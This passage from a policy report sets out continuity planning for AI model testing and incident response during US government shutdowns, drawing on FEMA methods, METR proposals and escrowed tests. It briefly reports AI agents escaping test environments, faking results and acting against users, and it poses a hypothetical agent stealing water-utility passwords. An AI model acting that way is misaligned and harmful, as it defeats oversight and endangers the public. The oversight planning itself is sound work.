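The first entry in that group concerns an AI agent at Meta whose advice reportedly exposed sensitive data to employees not allowed to see it. The incident happened on 18 March but entered the database only in May or later. A delay of six weeks or more is acceptable for research but far too long for a warning. The database also can't include incidents that nobody has disclosed. KQED pointed out that by July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had reported models escaping from tests, and that the others' silence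 did not prove they had nothing to report. Meta has since disclosed incidents of its own.

Even so, a public list preserves a record that no administration can withdraw. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has made a narrower list of 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Listing incidents together can reveal a pattern among cases that might each look like an accident.

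### Getting past the developer's permission

The most serious objection to private evaluators is that a developer can refuse them, or accept them and then choose what they examine. METR wants developers to track incidents systematically and to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones, with the ability to run the models involved and study the training data. This would fix the main defect of the Hugging Face investigation, but developers' participation would still be voluntary.

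State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have gone further by requiring yearly outside audits, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Wiener believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. That is hard to prove, since an auditor who visits once a year could easily miss a problem that develops in a few weeks. Newsom's November proposals include independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use, which is a much better fit for how developers work.

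Wider access makes leaks and theft more likely, and developers have good reason to worry about their model weights. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps some information from most of METR's own staff. Evaluators can also work inside the developer's offices, as the METR and Redwood researchers did. The US centre is working on a technical remedy with the nonprofit OpenMined, whose PySyft software lets researchers analyse confidential data without seeing it or taking a copy (Collins, 2026, *NIST’s CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*).

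Such software might one day let a private evaluator run a secret government test without learning the questions. It wouldn't help much during a shutdown if a federal employee with a clearance still had to operate the government's end. The practical choice for now is to have private evaluators do the unclassified work and to say plainly that nobody has done the classified part. The government could also sponsor clearances for a few outside specialists, but it would have to start months before it needed them.

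Conflicts of interest are difficult to avoid because so few people understand frontier models. By the time the Carnegie study appeared, one member of its writing group had joined Anthropic and one of its advisers had joined OpenAI. The study discloses both moves, and there is no sign that either affected it. But an evaluator may be tempted to go easy on a company they hope to work for, and disclosure alone doesn't remove that temptation.

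The way auditors are paid is easier to fix. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues changed how factories' pollution auditors worked. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor, and auditors often reported that factories met the legal pollution limit when they did not. In the experiment, auditors were assigned at random and paid a fixed fee from a central fund, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less. The risk from an AI model is much harder to measure than pollution, and repeating a confidential evaluation would cost more. Still, California could use the same idea by having its registry assign auditors and collect the fees.

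Even an honest evaluator with good access can't order a developer to do anything. If METR found a serious danger during a shutdown, it could tell the company, and then the public if its agreement allowed. It could also report the finding through California's portal, which accepts reports from anyone, to a government with some legal power. But its confidentiality agreements might forbid using the portal. A short state law protecting evaluators who report an imminent danger to the emergency office would remove that obstacle without federal help.

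## A continuity plan for evaluation and incident response

METR can test a model during a shutdown only if the developer has agreed to give it access, and a state emergency office can do little with a technical report unless it knows which expert to call. Somebody has to make these arrangements before the US centre stops work. Governments can do this through continuity planning, which they already use, mainly to prepare for disasters and attacks.

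### How governments plan for interruptions

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) writes the continuity rules for US federal agencies. Under FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Essential Functions Risk Identification and Management* (2024), an agency starts by listing its functions and the legal authority for each. It then identifies the essential ones, which can't wait until an emergency is over. For each, it sets a "maximum tolerable downtime", the longest interruption it can accept before its mission suffers too much damage.

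Next, the agency works out what each function needs, including leaders, staff, equipment, data, a place to work and enough money for at least 30 days. FEMA wants these entries to be specific. One of its examples is four licensed civil engineers with secret clearances, ready at a backup site within eight hours.

The agency ranks dangers by multiplying three scores from 1 to 5: how likely an event is, how vulnerable the function is, and how badly the event would disrupt it. An AI office that tests models before release might give a funding lapse in the next three years a 4 for likelihood and, without a reserve, a 5 for both vulnerability and impact, for a total of 100. A reserve could cut the last two scores to 2 and 3, and the total to 24. A flood at the office might score only 1 × 3 × 4, or 12, even with no preparation. These scores are guesses, and multiplying them is crude, but they suggest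 that the office should set money aside before it rents a second building.

FEMA gives agencies four main ways to reduce a risk. They can spread a function across several sites in normal times (distribution), hand it to other staff in an emergency (devolution), move their own staff elsewhere (relocation), or strengthen what they already have (hardening). After a handover or a move, the function must be running within 12 hours and able to continue for 30 days.

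FEMA's *Federal Executive Branch Continuity Program Management Requirements* (2024) requires each order of succession to include at least three positions whose holders can take over leadership. The order lists positions instead of people, so it stays valid when somebody resigns. A separate written delegation sets out what a successor may decide, and when that authority starts and ends. Without one, an acting head may not know whether they can sign a contract.

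Departments decide how far these rules apply to their smaller offices, so the US centre may not have its own plan. State offices and nonprofit evaluators could use FEMA's *Continuity Guidance Circular* (2024), which is for all kinds of organisations.

The federal rules may change. President Trump's *Executive Order 14239* (2025) ordered a review of national continuity policy within 180 days and called the government's system of essential functions "bureaucratic and complicated". No replacement for FEMA's 2024 directives seems to be public.

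### A shutdown is not a flood

Disaster planners usually assume that something has damaged the agency and that its leaders want to get it working again. In a shutdown, the offices and computers are intact and the staff are healthy, but the law bars most employees from working. Moving to another site doesn't help, because the staff there are on furlough too.

FEMA wants a backup site far enough from the main site that the same disaster won't hit both. To withstand a political disruption, the backup needs a separate budget and must answer to different officials. CISA is a natural partner for the US centre in an emergency, but one funding lapse can close most of both, and both answer to the same president.

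Shutdowns are easier to prepare for than earthquakes in one respect, because agencies know in advance when funding will run out. But they can last longer than FEMA's 30 days. An agency that had prepared for 30 days in October 2025 would have run out of money with 13 days of the lapse left.

New instructions from political leaders are harder to plan for, because the leaders who approve an agency's list of essential functions may also want one of those functions to stop.

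There is also a dispute about how broadly to plan. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026) argues that preparing for all hazards in the same way "has reached the limit of its utility", and that planners should concentrate on realistic risks instead of "extreme, speculative, or fantastical scenarios". The strategy doesn't mention funding lapses, but after three in seven months, they are a realistic risk.

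*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) takes nearly the opposite view and favours general capabilities. It argues that capabilities built for one scenario rarely work well in others, and that even the most likely scenario may never happen as predicted. It points to the United Kingdom, which ranks the risks and also assesses what its government can do in a crisis.

A small testing office can use both approaches. It needs another biologist whether its only one has resigned or is on furlough, so it makes sense to plan for the expert's absence. The plan also has to consider the cause, because a reserve would pay a furloughed biologist but would not replace one who resigned.

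Much of the published work on AI emergencies concerns the emergency itself. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* lists studies of emergency powers, loss-of-control plans and international crisis protocols, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) cites preparedness work by RAND and Apollo Research. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates countries' incident response partly by whether they have an emergency plan that covers AI and have run an exercise with an AI scenario since 2024. A country could meet both criteria and still have no staff working to carry out the plan during a government shutdown.

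### A plan for a 40-person office

The plan below is for an imaginary US testing office with 40 staff and a budget of $15 million a year, preparing for a 60-day funding lapse. **All the numbers are illustrative**, including the assumed cost of about $300,000 a year per employee, or $50,000 for 60 days.

| Function | Minimum staff | Longest tolerable gap | Legal basis for working in a lapse | Money set aside | Backup body | What cannot be transferred |
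|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading incident reports | 2, taking turns on call | 12 hours | Non-annual funds | $100,000 | California's emergency office | Classified reports |
| Responding to a live incident | 4, borrowed from testing | 1 day | Protection of life and property | $100,000 for computing | The developer, with METR checking its repair | The federal government's own judgement of the danger |
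| Testing models before release | 6 (4 cyber, 2 chemistry and biology) | 7 days | Non-annual funds | $300,000 for staff, $500,000 for computing | METR, or UK AISI if the White House doesn't object | Classified tests |
| Publishing results | 1 | 3 days for a warning, 30 for a report | Non-annual funds | $50,000 | UK AISI, for joint reports | Decisions to declassify |
| Guarding and updating tests | 2 | 30 days | Non-annual funds | $100,000 | A private partner such as Scale | Classified questions |
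| Standards work | None | 60 days | None, so work stops | None | International committees | The office's own final guidance |

The plan keeps 11 people at work and needs $1.15 million, less than half the cost of a 60-day reserve for the whole office. None of the backups depends on the Commerce Department's annual appropriation.

The seven-day gap for testing is the time the office can lose and still finish if a developer allows 30 days for a review and a full set of tests takes 23. If a developer allowed only three days, the office could not tolerate any gap and would need to decide in advance which tests to run first.

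The plan allows a 12-hour gap between checks for incident reports because two people can't watch an inbox around the clock for two months, but they can take turns checking it each morning and evening. The office would pay them from non-annual funds so they could start on the first day of a lapse without having to argue that reading messages protects life and property.

Standards work stops completely because a delay of a few weeks rarely hurts anyone. An office that calls all its work essential will struggle to defend any of it to lawyers and budget officials.

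The plan also needs an order of succession, starting with the deputy head, then the chief scientist, then the head of testing. All three must be among the people allowed to work during a lapse, because a successor on furlough can't take over. Three is FEMA's minimum, which is rather low for such a small office. The October plan to move three senior officials of the US centre to the White House, which Reuters relayed, could have removed everyone on such a list in a day. A fourth successor from another part of NIST would help.

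Current funding ends on 11 December 2026, which leaves only days to prepare. An office could still write an order of succession, set up an on-call rota and ask its lawyers to approve a draft emergency recall notice. Agreements with backup evaluators would probably take months.

### Forty-three days with and without the plan

Suppose a funding lapse lasts 43 days, as in 2025. On the evening of day 3, Developer A reports that one of its AI agents has stolen passwords from a firm that controls pumps for several water utilities. On day 5, Developer B submits a new model for a 30-day review. The office's acting head leaves on day 10.

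| Day | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All 40 staff close their projects and go home. | Eleven people stay at work, and 29 go home. |
| 3 | Developer A's report arrives in an unattended inbox. | The report arrives late in the evening. |
| 4 | Developer A phones an evaluator it knows, who isn't allowed to help. | The person on call reads the report at 7 a.m. Four cyber specialists start to reproduce the attack, and the office alerts CISA. |
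| 5 | Developer B's review period begins, with nobody to do the review. | The chemistry and biology specialists start on Developer B's model. A substitute evaluator takes the unclassified agent tests. |
| 6 | A manager gets legal approval to recall four specialists, who start on the attack. | The office confirms how the agent got in and tells Developer A. |
| 8 | The specialists are still working on the attack. | The utilities have replaced the stolen passwords, and the emergency ends. |
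| 9 | The specialists find that another company's agents have the same weakness. | The cyber specialists start testing Developer B's model. |
| 10 | The acting head leaves before approving a warning to the other company. | The deputy takes over the same afternoon, with written authority to spend the reserve and share urgent findings. |
| 14 | The parent agency's director approves the warning. | Testing continues. |
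| 32 | Nobody has tested Developer B's model. | The office finishes its tests and sends Developer B the results. |
| 35 | The review period ends, and Developer B releases the model. | Developer B releases the model after fixing the worst flaw. |
| 44 | Staff return and start testing a model that is already public. | The other 29 staff return. |

The plan saves only two days at the start of the incident, because even an unprepared office may recall staff once lawyers agree that lives are at risk. Those two days could matter a lot to the water utilities, since the passwords would still work during them. The warning to the other company takes four more days after the acting head leaves, although the specialists already know what it needs to include.

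The plan makes a bigger difference for Developer B's model, which the government otherwise wouldn't test until after the release. With the plan, the office finishes three days before the deadline, but only because the water emergency is short. The cyber specialists can't start on the model until day 9, which uses up four of the seven spare days in their schedule. If the emergency lasted past day 12, the office would need more time or would have to skip some of the cyber tests.

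One team would struggle with two serious incidents at once. The office could put more people on the reserve, but it would be cheaper to have outside evaluators take over more of the testing when its own staff are busy. Those evaluators would need the right tests and the developer's permission in advance.

### Tests held in trust

A second organisation could keep a copy of the office's private tests and run them if the office stops operating. Software companies use a similar arrangement called escrow. A supplier leaves its source code with a neutral company, which releases the code to customers if the supplier goes out of business.

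The AI office would need to deposit the list of questions, the scoring instructions, the software that runs the tests and the results from a few older models. The holder could run those models first and check that it got roughly the same scores. Small differences in method can change the results, so the holder should practise running the tests before an emergency.

The office could encrypt the deposit and split the key among three organisations, such as itself, the holder and a state agency, so that opening it takes any two of them. If the office closed, the other two could still open the deposit. The agreement should allow this after an event that everyone can observe, such as a funding lapse or seven days without a reply, so that they don't have to judge whether the office is working properly.

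A deposit goes out of date as the office writes new questions. FEMA asks agencies to choose a "recovery point", the moment before a disruption from which they can restore their data. If the office updates its deposit every three months, it could lose almost three months of new work. Monthly updates would reduce that loss but give staff more to do.

Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) that NIST's AI Technology Evaluation already grades models on exclusive data. The unit behind it might therefore be a good place to keep the US centre's tests if the centre lost its specialists. It would be less useful in a shutdown, because the same funding lapse could close both. Scale has a different budget and built one of the centre's tests, DualChem.

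Private holders would need cleared staff and secure facilities to take the classified questions. The Energy Department's national laboratories have both, and contractors run most of them, so they seem a reasonable choice for this part of the work. But their government funding can also run out, so the office would need to commit money in advance.

### Contracts that last through a lapse

FEMA tells agencies to write continuity terms covering at least 30 days into their contracts and agreements. An AI testing office should aim for 60 days and list the tasks a contractor can do without daily supervision or access to government systems.

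Funding a contract in advance usually means committing the money but not yet paying it, since US law generally stops agencies from paying for services they haven't received. The contractor does the work during the lapse and may have to wait for payment. A large company can afford that more easily than a small nonprofit, so the office should find out how long its chosen evaluator could wait.

A testing contract that ended in March would be safer than one that ended on 30 September, the most predictable date for a funding lapse. CISA's agreement with MS-ISAC ended on that date in 2025.

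### Naming a substitute evaluator

A developer's agreement with the office could name another evaluator to take over if the office can't review a model. Without that clause, the developer would have to decide during the shutdown whether to wait, find its own evaluator or release the model untested.

A workable clause would cover five things:

- **When it applies:** the office hasn't confirmed that it can start within three days, or it asks for help.
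- **Access:** the substitute gets the same version of the model, with the same safeguards removed, and the same exemption from the developer's terms of service.
- **Time:** the review period starts when the substitute gets access.
- **Results:** the developer sees them at once, and the office gets a full copy when it reopens.
- **Danger:** the substitute may report an imminent threat to a state or federal emergency office, whatever its confidentiality agreement says.

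The clause would also help developers. If the review period stopped during the lapse, a substitute that started after three days would cut Developer B's wait from 69 days to 33. A more predictable release date would give developers a good reason to accept the clause, even in a voluntary agreement.

The developer and the office should choose the substitute evaluator before anyone knows which model it will test. Otherwise, the developer could look for the most lenient evaluator, or the office could choose one it knows the developer dislikes. They should also name a second choice, especially if the first is UK AISI, in case the White House objects again.

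FEMA encourages agencies to share work in normal times because a sudden handover can go wrong. The office could ask the substitute to run one small part of every review. The substitute would then already have working access and know the developer's engineers when it had to do more. This would cost money even in years without a shutdown, but it would also give the office a second opinion.

### Publishing by a fixed date

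In the June 2026 halt, officials reportedly stopped the US centre's public reports by issuing an instruction. Automatic publication dates would make such an instruction harder to hide. The office might promise, for example, to publish a summary 30 days after a model's release unless a named official signed a public notice explaining the delay. In the scenario, the summary of Developer B's results would come out on day 65.

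If the developer hadn't fixed a serious flaw, an official could delay the report by another 30 days, but would have to renew the delay publicly each time.

ABC News compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose results the road safety agency publishes. Car buyers expect those results and can notice when they are missing. An AI office could create a similar expectation by publishing a schedule of its reports, without describing unreleased models.

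Scheduling a report to publish automatically doesn't guarantee that it will appear. NIST didn't update most of its web pages during the 2025 lapse, and an official can cancel a scheduled post. A partner could hold the finished summary and publish it on the agreed date. This would work best for joint reports such as the Kimi K3 assessment, where the British institute had done part of the testing and already had the results. An American developer would have to agree in advance if a report used its confidential information.

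### What backups can make worse

Backups may reduce the pressure to fund the main office. If private evaluators and British officials test every model during a shutdown, members of Congress could conclude that the country doesn't need a federal testing office. The administration already wants companies and states to take more responsibility. In its resilience strategy, the White House calls for less dependence on federal help, and in September Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing", as ABC News reported.

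Some evidence supports this worry. MS-ISAC started charging its members after it lost federal money, and its survival made the cut easier to tolerate. But several organisations prepared backups for the CVE list in 2025, and the government later gave the list a more secure place in CISA's budget.

Public pressure to end a shutdown also depends on people noticing the harm. In January 2019, a shortage of air traffic controllers delayed flights at major airports, and that year's long shutdown ended the same day. The public would not notice if a testing office skipped an AI model's chemistry test. Closing the office completely would therefore put the public at risk without putting much pressure on Congress. It seems better to keep the backups, limit them to about 60 days, and publish a list of the tests that nobody could run.

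Leaks are a more practical problem. If each organisation with a copy of a test had a 2% chance of leaking it each year, the chance that at least one of three would leak it would be about 6%. After a leak, a developer could train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the scores would no longer measure the model's real abilities. Some questions might also help someone make a weapon.

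The office could write two versions of each important test, with different questions of similar difficulty, and give the second organisation only one. A leak there would spoil only that version. Writing both is expensive for a small office, so it should probably start with less sensitive tests, such as whether hostile text in an email can take control of an AI agent. The office may do better to keep the most dangerous biology questions to itself, even if nobody can use them during a lapse.

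No continuity plan can stop leaders who want to end the testing, because they can remove testing from the list of essential functions, cancel a contract or order staff to spend the reserve on something else. Federal News Network's *Recent disruptions ask* (2026) quotes Tom Brandt, who stresses "the buy-in of your top level leadership" in preparing agencies for unexpected risks. If evaluators wrote a plan and the commerce secretary ignored it, the plan would probably fail in its first week.

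The plan could still protect the work from neglect and confusion, which are common in a shutdown, and it would force a hostile official to make several visible decisions instead of one quiet one. The strongest protection may be a separate contract between the developer and the substitute evaluator, which the office's leaders couldn't cancel because they wouldn't be a party to it. The White House could still ask the developer to stop, as it did with British testing in September, but the developer would then have to decide whether to break the contract.
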